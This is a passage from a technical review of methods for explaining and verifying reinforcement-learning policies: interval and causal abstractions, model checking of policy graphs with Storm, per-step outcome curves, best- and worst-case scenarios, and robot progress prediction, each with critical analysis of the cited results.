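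Bacci and Parker tested the method on three simulated tasks: keeping a ball bouncing by hitting it with a paddle, driving a car without running into the one in front, and balancing a pole. The regions were rectangles, octagons or more general shapes. An optional shortcut saved time by reusing an earlier region if it enclosed the new one. The table shows some of the results. Those for the ball cover the larger of two sets of starting states.

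| Task | Shape | φ | Reuses regions | Abstract states | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 20 steps | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 7,796 | 63% | 30 |
| Ball, 20 steps | Rectangles | 0.1 | No | 23,337 | 0.6% | 91 |
| Ball, 20 steps | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 6,273 | 0% | 33 |
| Car, 7 steps | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 3,776 | 62% | 29 |
| Car, 7 steps | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 16,899 | 3.1% | 152 |
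| Pole, 6 steps | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 14,726 | 5.7% | 71 |

The three results for the ball describe the same policy, and the octagons prove that it never fails within 20 steps. The bound of 63% is also correct, but it is above zero only because the regions used to compute it are crude. A node labeled "at most 63%" could therefore be perfectly safe, and a reader could not tell, because the method gives no useful lower bound.

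Computing these bounds also takes a long time. The numbers of steps in the table are typically the largest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours, even though the networks had only two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units and the environments' equations were known. Most of the time went into building the model rather than solving it. A bound for six or seven steps can support a warning of immediate danger, but it can't replace the failure probability for a whole episode. The experiments didn't cover the remaining horizon.

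### Best and worst cases for a grouped model

An upper and a lower limit together would show how much the states in a node differ. In *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) calculate both for models with a finite number of states. They group states by "causes", their term for minimal sets of conditions that guarantee an outcome, such as a low risk.

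The example is an electric taxi that has to deliver a passenger without running out of battery. The method first solves the full model to find each state's risk. It then searches for causes, such as a battery level of at least 1 at the charging station, and groups the states that satisfy the same causes. Whether the passenger is on board does not affect the battery, so the groups ignore it. CAPS labels its nodes with similar conditions, but a person has to supply them.

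Schmidt and colleagues compare three ways to calculate the transitions between groups of states. The first averages the probabilities of a group's states, and the second gives their range. The third treats the model as a game in which an opponent picks one actual state from the group at every visit. They prove that the second and third methods always give upper and lower bounds on the true value of every state in the group. Values calculated from averages can be too high or too low.

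The theorem concerns the best achievable policy, but it also covers a trained policy, which amounts to a model with only one action per state. In the three-state example, merging B and C into one node M gives these limits:

| | True values | Limits from ranges | Limits from the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability from A | 10% | 0% to 29% | 0% to 20% |
| Failure probability from M | 20% (B), 0% (C) | 0% to 29% | 0% to 20% |
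| Remaining horizon from A | 2.5 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Remaining horizon from M | 1 (B), 2 (C) | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |

For M, the game's limits are exactly the values of B and C. The ranges give a higher worst case because they allow B's 20% chance of failure to be combined with a chance of staying in M, which only C has. Averaging with equal weights, as Schmidt and colleagues do, would give a failure probability of 13% for both A and M. A label of "0% to 20%" shows that M may contain states with very different risks.

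In tests on standard models, the simplest version of the causal grouping kept less than 20% of the states in 13 of 14 cases. A finer version gave narrow limits in 10 of the 14. The game was usually more precise than the ranges, and its two limits were often equal.

The method has to solve the whole model before simplifying it, and the search for causes sometimes ran for 12 hours without finishing. This is a serious drawback for analysing models that are too large to solve, but it matters less for explanation, where the aim may be to present known results readably. Schmidt and colleagues also reused causes from small models in larger versions of the same task. The groups stayed small, but the resulting policies were sometimes as bad as possible.

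The tests covered only probabilities. PRISM and Storm currently can't compute expected rewards for models whose transition probabilities are given as ranges if any of those ranges includes zero, as several do in the merged example. The limits on the horizon are easy to work out by hand for a graph this small.

### Checking a CAPS graph with Storm

All these methods start from a model of the environment. Le and colleagues instead gave Storm a CAPS graph, whose transition probabilities come from recorded runs. They marked each node as safe or unsafe by comparing its risk critic value with a threshold. Storm then checked whether the agent's probability of reaching the goal without first entering an unsafe node was at least a required value, such as 95%. An agent that stays in safe nodes but never reaches the goal also fails this check.

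The tests used Navigation2, a maze and a simulated medical task in which the agent chooses insulin doses to keep a patient's glucose level within a safe range. For comparison, Le and colleagues built graphs with k-means. Action fidelity is the share of nodes in which the graph preserves the policy's action.

| Task | Fidelity, CAPS | Fidelity, k-means | Violations found by Storm, CAPS | Violations found by Storm, k-means |
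|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation2 | 83% | 60% | 5 to 11 | 2 |
| Maze | 51% | 36% | 5 to 11 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 37% | 25% | 5 to 11 | 0 |

CAPS clearly preserves actions better, but in the insulin task most nodes in its graph still have the wrong action. The larger number of violations is weaker evidence in its favour, because a bad graph can also produce false alarms.

The critic's threshold adds another source of error. If the threshold is 0.25 and every run passes through a node from which 30% of runs fail, that node counts as unsafe, so Storm would calculate that the agent violates the requirement in every run. The node in the earlier example that mixes safe states with a few whose risk is 60% would count as safe, because its average risk is only 6%.

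### Violations on the graph and in the simulator

Le and colleagues write that if Storm finds a violation, the policy is certainly unsafe. This doesn't follow, because a path on a merged graph may combine pieces of different runs. The graph in the earlier example with L, R and M contains a path from L through M to failure, which no real run can take. Replaying the path in the simulator would expose the error, but the paper's main text describes no such check. A single unsafe path also doesn't show that a policy violates a requirement allowing 5% of runs to fail, unless the path's probability is above 5%.

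If Storm finds no violation, the policy may still be unsafe, because the graph may lack important transitions. Le and colleagues therefore add a search in the simulator, which runs the agent from the recorded states with the highest estimated risk. The disagreement among five networks trained on the recorded data indicates how unfamiliar each situation is. If a situation is too familiar, the search alters the state to make it less so.

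The search found 94 violations in the maze and 86 in Navigation2, compared with 5 to 11 for Storm. But Storm counts paths on a graph, while the search counts runs in which the critic's value passed its threshold. The search also deliberately starts in risky states, so its results are not failure rates. The published algorithm doesn't check whether the agent could reach the altered states by itself.

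With the safety shield in place, Storm found no violations in either task, but the search found 63 in one and 57 in the other. Le and colleagues conclude that a shielded agent can wrongly pass the formal check. That may be right, but some of the search's violations could be false alarms, because the critic estimates the risk without the shield. Running the shielded agent from the states the search flagged and counting collisions would settle the question.

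### What the guarantee assumes

According to the theoretical guarantee of Le and colleagues, if the policy can violate the safety requirement, the probability that Storm and the search together miss a violation is at most δ. The proof relies on three assumptions:

- Every unsafe run either appears on the CAPS graph or begins in a node marked as high-risk.
- The critic's error is below a fixed limit for every state and action.
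- The five networks recognise unfamiliar situations, except with a probability of at most δ.

The first assumption contains much of the conclusion. CAPS counts recorded transitions, so it can miss a dangerous transition that never occurred in the data. The third assumption doesn't solve this problem, because being able to recognise an unfamiliar situation doesn't ensure that the search visits it. The search has a limited number of runs, and the proof doesn't show that they are enough to reach every unfamiliar region. The experiments don't test whether the assumptions hold.

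Storm's calculation is correct for whatever graph it is given, but whether the result holds for the agent depends on how the graph was built. COOL-MC builds the policy's own chain, so its results hold for the agent to the extent that the environment model is accurate. In the interval model of Bacci and Parker, the ranges cover everything the agent can do in the modelled environment. An upper bound on the probability of failure therefore applies to the agent, but a dangerous path in the graph may be one that the agent can never take. A CAPS graph can both omit real transitions and contain impossible paths, so neither a pass nor a violation proves anything about the agent.

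Reporting probabilities as ranges could show the sampling error in such a graph. If 2 of the 40 recorded transitions from a node lead to failure, the estimate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval by Wilson's formula is 1.4% to 16.5%. If the agent spends ten steps in nodes like this one, the probability of failure is between 13% and 84%. The range would narrow with more data but would still describe only the node's average.

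## From two averages to outcomes at each future step, 2023 to 2026

Even when exact, the two numbers don't show when a failure would happen. Suppose that in one state the agent fails at the next step with probability 0.2 and otherwise succeeds at step 11. The expected number of remaining steps is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 11 = 9. In another state, every run ends at step 9, and 20% end in failure. A policy graph would label both states with 9 steps and 20%, but a supervisor would have time to intervene only in the second.

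### A probability for each future step

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, replace a single average with a sequence of numbers, one for each future step up to a chosen limit. The user first picks an outcome function o, which gives a number for each transition from one state to the next. The expected future outcome is then

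O(h; s, a) = E[o at step h, after taking action a in state s and then following the policy],

where h = 0 refers to the immediate result of the action. If o is the reward, the sequence shows when the agent can expect its rewards. If o is 1 when a certain event happens and 0 otherwise, O is the probability that the event happens at step h. Multiplying each term by γʰ and adding them all up gives the ordinary Q-value, so the method splits an existing quantity into its parts.

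If failure ends the episode, it can happen only once, and the probability of failing within H steps is the sum

F(H) = O(0) + O(1) + … + O(H − 1).

For the two states above, F(5) is 20% for the first and 0% for the second, while F(9) is 20% for both. The event has to be the first failure, because if the agent can fail several times in a run, the sum of the probabilities at each step is the expected number of failures, which may exceed 1. With a second curve for success, one can also recover the remaining horizon by averaging the possible run lengths, each weighted by the probability that the run ends then. One can therefore calculate both averages from the curves if they extend far enough, but not the reverse.

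Each probability on a curve is the chance as of the present moment. If the curve shows a 10% chance of failure at step 20 and half of all runs end before step 20, a run that reaches step 20 has a 20% chance of failing there.

### Learning the curves from data

The method needs no model of the environment. For each number of steps H, it learns a table Q(H; s, a) with the expected total outcome over the next H steps. After a transition from s to s′ with outcome o, it applies the update

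Q(H; s, a) ← Q(H; s, a) + α [o + Q(H − 1; s′, a′) − Q(H; s, a)],

where a′ is an action that the policy would take in s′, α is the learning rate and Q(0) is always zero. (This is the version without discounting, which Ruggeri and colleagues used in their experiments.) Suppose the current estimate for failing within ten steps is 0.30, the agent has just taken a safe step, and the estimate for failing within nine steps of the next state is 0.50. With α = 0.1, the first estimate rises to 0.32. Subtracting Q(h) from Q(h + 1) gives the expected outcome at step h.

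The update uses the action that the policy would take in s′, so the action a can be any action. The data can therefore come from an agent that sometimes explores, and the method also estimates the outcomes of actions that the policy never takes. A user can then compare the curves for two actions in the same state to see why the agent chose one over the other.

Ruggeri and colleagues write that one can't learn the outcome at each step directly from exploratory data, so they learn the totals first. This seems mistaken, because the expected outcome h steps after an action is the average of the expected outcome h − 1 steps after the policy's next action, and an update based on this relation can use the same data. But learning the totals has an advantage for warnings, since Q(H) for a first failure is already the probability of failing within H steps.

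They prove that the estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The proof covers estimates stored in tables but not those made by neural networks. It also doesn't quite cover their experiments, for which they list a single learning rate of 0.1. A constant rate leaves some random error, as it did in the learned probabilities of Cruz and colleagues.

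### A taxi that may run out of fuel

The experiments use a small simulated city in which a taxi must pick up and drop off a passenger. Each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of leaving the taxi stuck in traffic. The taxi can hold 20 units and refuel at one place. The episode ends when it delivers the passenger or runs out of fuel. Ruggeri and colleagues trained a policy for 500,000 steps, then learned curves over 30 steps for six events: picking up, dropping off, refuelling, running out of fuel, getting stuck and moving.

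One comparison is between two states that differ by one unit of fuel. With 10 units, the taxi will most likely pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and deliver them around step 9 or 10, with some risk of running out of fuel at step 10. With 9 units, it will probably refuel first, between steps 4 and 12, and deliver the passenger between steps 23 and 29. The curves show that the policy has learned a refueling threshold between 9 and 10 units, which neither a horizon nor a failure probability would explain.

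In another state, the policy moves south, and the user asks why it doesn't move east. After moving south, the taxi will probably deliver the passenger at step 7, but it has about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. This fits a route of six moves with exactly six units of fuel, where the chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%. If the taxi moves east, it goes to the fuel station first. The risk of running out of fuel is similar on both routes, so the policy takes the shorter one. A developer might conclude that the problem is the design of the task rather than the policy.

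The curves can end before the episode does. In the case with 9 units of fuel, the drop-off comes near the end of the 30 steps shown, so a few more delays would push it past the last step. Ruggeri and colleagues show that a cut-off after H steps can omit at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) of the Q-value when outcomes lie between −1 and 1. With H = 30 and the policy's discount factor γ = 0.99, this limit is 74, which is too large to offer real assurance.

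### How accurate the curves were

The taxi's world is small enough to calculate the true probabilities exactly. Ruggeri and colleagues compared them with the learned probabilities in all states that the policy visited in 10,000 episodes. The table shows typical errors in percentage points, calculated as the square roots of the mean squared errors they reported.

| Event | Typical error, policy's action | Largest error, policy's action | Typical error, other actions | Largest error, other actions |
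|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 1.4 | 12 | 1.0 | 44 |
| Pick-up | 1.0 | 18 | 1.0 | 21 |
| Refuelling | 0.7 | 23 | 1.3 | 21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.2 | 17 | 0.3 | 34 |
| Stuck in traffic | 1.6 | 28 | 1.6 | 48 |
| Moving | 2.2 | 28 | 2.4 | 78 |

Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable. The typical errors support this, and few other methods have been tested so directly. But the error for running out of fuel is the smallest partly because this rarely happens. As with the Brier score, always predicting zero looks accurate when failures are rare. The largest errors are a concern for anyone who relies on the curve in one particular state, especially when comparing the policy's action with an alternative.

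The errors were mostly underestimates, because all tables start at zero and the estimates for long horizons are learned from those for shorter ones. Such errors accumulate when one adds up the probabilities along a curve. If the probability of failing at each of 30 steps is 0.2 percentage points too low, the probability of failing within 30 steps is 6 percentage points too low. The paper doesn't report errors for these totals.

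The method needs a moderate amount of training and storage for a small task. Learning the curves took 5 million steps, ten times as many as training the policy. For each event, the method stores a number for every state, action and horizon, which would be about 220,000 numbers if the city is the usual five-by-five grid. The full explanation of a single action contains 210 numbers, since there are seven probabilities (the six events and "terminated") at each of 30 steps. Ruggeri and colleagues did not test whether people can use these probabilities.

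### What people made of curves

A similar method has been shown to users. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) changed the networks of Atari agents to predict each of the next 40 rewards separately, plus the sum of all later ones. In Space Invaders, the predictions show a reward every eight or nine steps. The first two appear as sharp peaks, while the third and fourth spread over several steps because their timing is less certain. In these games, the agent's training clips each reward to 0 or 1, so the expected reward at a step equals the probability of receiving a reward then.

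This method requires retraining the agent, which took about seven hours on one graphics processor. The new agents scored about as well as the originals, but the curves describe the new agents rather than the originals. Towers and colleagues checked that the predicted rewards add up to roughly the original agent's Q-values. This check doesn't test when the rewards are predicted to arrive, since a curve with every peak ten steps late could have nearly the same sum.

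In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, 100 people tried to identify which of four goals an agent in the game Ms. Pacman was pursuing. They were right 34.9% of the time when shown a version of these reward curves with a description in words, and 53.0% of the time when shown short videos of the agent in similar situations. Random guessing would give 25%. Participants also rated the curves lowest of the four explanations for ease of use and understanding.

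Most of the curves' small advantage came from one goal, losing a life as fast as possible, which participants identified in about half the cases. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could recognize it from the sign. For the other three goals, accuracy averaged about 30%. A curve labelled "runs out of fuel" would probably be easier to understand than one labelled "reward", but nobody has tested this.

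### Best, worst and most probable scenarios

Separate curves also don't show which events occur in the same run. If half of all runs refuel and a fifth later run out of fuel, you can't tell from the curves whether the runs that ran out had refueled. An example run shows its events in order. In 2023, *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, by Saulières, Cooper and Bannay, proposed showing the user three such examples, each k steps long: the most probable one, the one with the best result for the agent and the one with the worst. By default, the result is the reward at the last step. To avoid absurd scenarios, the user can exclude transitions that are much less likely than the most likely one from the same state.

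Saulières and colleagues prove that finding these scenarios is W[1]-hard in k, which means that the search time probably has to grow with an ever higher power of the problem's size as the scenarios get longer. In their proof, the environment moves the agent at random along the links of a network, and the reward is the number of links missing between the points visited so far. The worst possible reward after k moves is zero exactly when the network contains k + 1 points, including the start, that are all linked to each other, and finding such a group is a well-known hard problem.

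In this construction, each state lists all the points visited, so the number of states is enormous. On a policy graph with 20 nodes, a program can find all three scenarios quickly by storing only the best way to reach each node at each step. But it may then return a path that no real run can take, as with the merged nodes discussed earlier.

For large problems, Saulières and colleagues treat the environment as a second agent. They train one version of it to minimise the original agent's reward and another to maximise it, using the same learning algorithm that produced the policy. Each version chooses among the transitions that are possible after the agent's action. This requires about two more training runs, but explanations then need very little computation because each scenario takes only k steps to generate.

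The most probable scenario is approximated by taking the most likely transition at every step, which can miss the most likely sequence. Suppose the first step leads to X with probability 0.55 and to Y with probability 0.45. From X, the run can continue in four equally likely ways, and from Y in only one. The approximation goes through X and gives a sequence with a probability of about 14%, while the sequence through Y has a probability of 45%.

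The experiments covered Frozen Lake, in which an agent crosses slippery ice with holes, and a task in which four drones must observe as much ground as possible in the wind. For each starting state, the researchers generated 10,000 random runs and calculated the share that were no worse than the supposed worst case and the share no better than the supposed best case.

| Task | Starting situations | Average score, best case | Average score, worst case |
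|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 | 20 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Drones | 30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because ties count in the method's favour. If 5% of runs fail and all others have the same result, a "worst case" in which nothing goes wrong would score 0.95. On another map, where a good agent can avoid every hole, the hostile environment learned nothing because it never caused a fall. Saulières and colleagues regard the absence of falls as strong evidence for the policy. It is encouraging, but a poorly trained hostile environment would also cause none.

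Three short scenarios are easy to read, but they don't include probabilities, so a worst case that happens in half of all runs looks the same as one that happens once in a million. They also stop after k steps, which was five or six in the experiments. For the second state at the start of this section, they would end before the failure at step 9.

### Which past action made failure likely

After a failure, a user may want to know where the run went wrong. In the same year, *Predicate-based explanation of Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr) proposed scoring each action in a recorded run by its effect on a predicate, such as "the agent is in a hole". The score is the probability that the predicate holds k steps after the action, minus the average of this probability over the other available actions. Whichever action comes first, the agent follows its policy afterwards.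 If the predicate is failure and failure is final, the score compares the actions' probabilities of failure within a fixed number of steps, much as CAPS does for forced actions.

In one run on Frozen Lake, the agent took five actions and ended in a hole. The second action has by far the highest score:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Action 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | −0.323 | 0.315 | −0.262 | −0.294 | −0.119 |
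| Fastest approximation | −0.400 | 0.467 | −0.467 | −0.333 | −0.067 |

The second action therefore made a fall about 32 percentage points more likely than the average alternative, while the other four made it less likely. The score measures what one could expect at the time, not how much the action contributed to this particular fall, which also depended on some bad luck.

Comparing an action with the average alternative can make a mistake look like a good choice. Suppose the agent's action has a 30% risk of failure and the three alternatives have risks of 0%, 90% and 90%. The alternatives average 60%, so the score is −0.3 and the action seems to have reduced the risk, even though a safe one was available. Comparing it with the best alternative would give +0.3.

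Exact scores require following every possible run for k steps, and Saulières and colleagues prove that this counting problem is also hard. To save time, they consider only the most likely transition in the last n steps. For runs of five actions in the drone task, this cut the average time from 28 seconds to 0.8 seconds. They report similarities of 0.92 to 0.995 between approximate and exact scores, where 1 means identical. But similarity can be high even when the scores are uninformative. In the run above, giving every action a score of zero would still produce a similarity of 0.86. It is more useful to compare which action each method scores as most important, and these matched in 87% of runs on Frozen Lake, 88% in the drone task and 76% in the game Connect 4.

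*Backward Explanations via Redefinition of Predicates* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2024) explains longer runs by working backwards. The method finds the most important of the last few actions, then identifies which features of the state before that action made the outcome likely. These features become the new predicate, and the search continues backwards from there. In the paper's example, Bob is no longer hungry because he ate, and he could eat because he had gone shopping. Explaining runs of 12 actions took 2 to 13 seconds.

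The links in such a chain can be weak. In a successful run on Frozen Lake, the key action in the last stretch had a score of 0.114, but two stretches further back the highest score was 0.0, because the new predicate had become so specific that no action made it likely. Saulières and colleagues warn that each link is only a possible cause of a possible cause. In Connect 4, however, three of the four actions the method selected helped build the winning diagonal. Both versions need a known transition function, so they can't explain a failure in an unmodelled environment. Neither paper tests the explanations on people.

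### Robots that predict their remaining steps

Some recent robot policies estimate their own progress while they act. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) trained a model on recorded demonstrations to predict the number of steps until the robot reaches its goal. The model outputs a probability for each possible number of steps instead of an average. In one illustrated run, when the robot is about to push a peg into a socket, nearly all the probability is on small numbers of steps. When the robot lets go too early, the prediction spreads over several peaks, from a quick recovery to a slow one, which an average would show only as an increase.

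Illustrated runs support these predictions, as does their usefulness in training, where they serve as a reward and detect success. On one set of tasks, spending 10% more robot time on practice with this reward raised the success rate from 45% to 75%. This result shows that the predictions generally track progress toward the goal, but not that the predicted numbers of steps are accurate. The model also learns only from goals that the recorded run reached, so it always assigns eventual success a total probability of 100% and can represent a long delay but not a failure.

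*LM-X* (Lou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot policy on more than 20,000 hours of recordings, including over 1,000 hours of failed runs. At each moment, the policy predicts a score that loses 1 point for each remaining step and a large constant C if the run fails. Like an ordinary value function, this score combines the expected remaining steps and the probability of failure into one number.

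Lou and colleagues checked the score on seven real-robot tasks, with 50 held-out runs for each. Within a run, the predicted score's rank correlation with the true score averaged 0.91. But the true score rises by one point at every step, in failed runs as well as successful ones, so elapsed time alone would have a correlation of 1. The prediction's occasional drops are more interesting evidence. In one sorting task, it dropped as soon as the robot turned away from an object without grasping it. Such a drop is useful to a supervisor, but it lowers the correlation.

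Lou and colleagues use a separate signal to warn of failures, a sudden rise in the policy's uncertainty about its next movements. They set the alarm threshold so that 10% of successful runs would trigger a false alarm, and tested it on ten failed runs per task. On average, the alarm came 1.54 seconds before the failure. The main results don't include the share of failures that triggered an alarm, which a supervisor would also need to know. Lou and colleagues state that neither the uncertainty nor the progress score is a failure probability.
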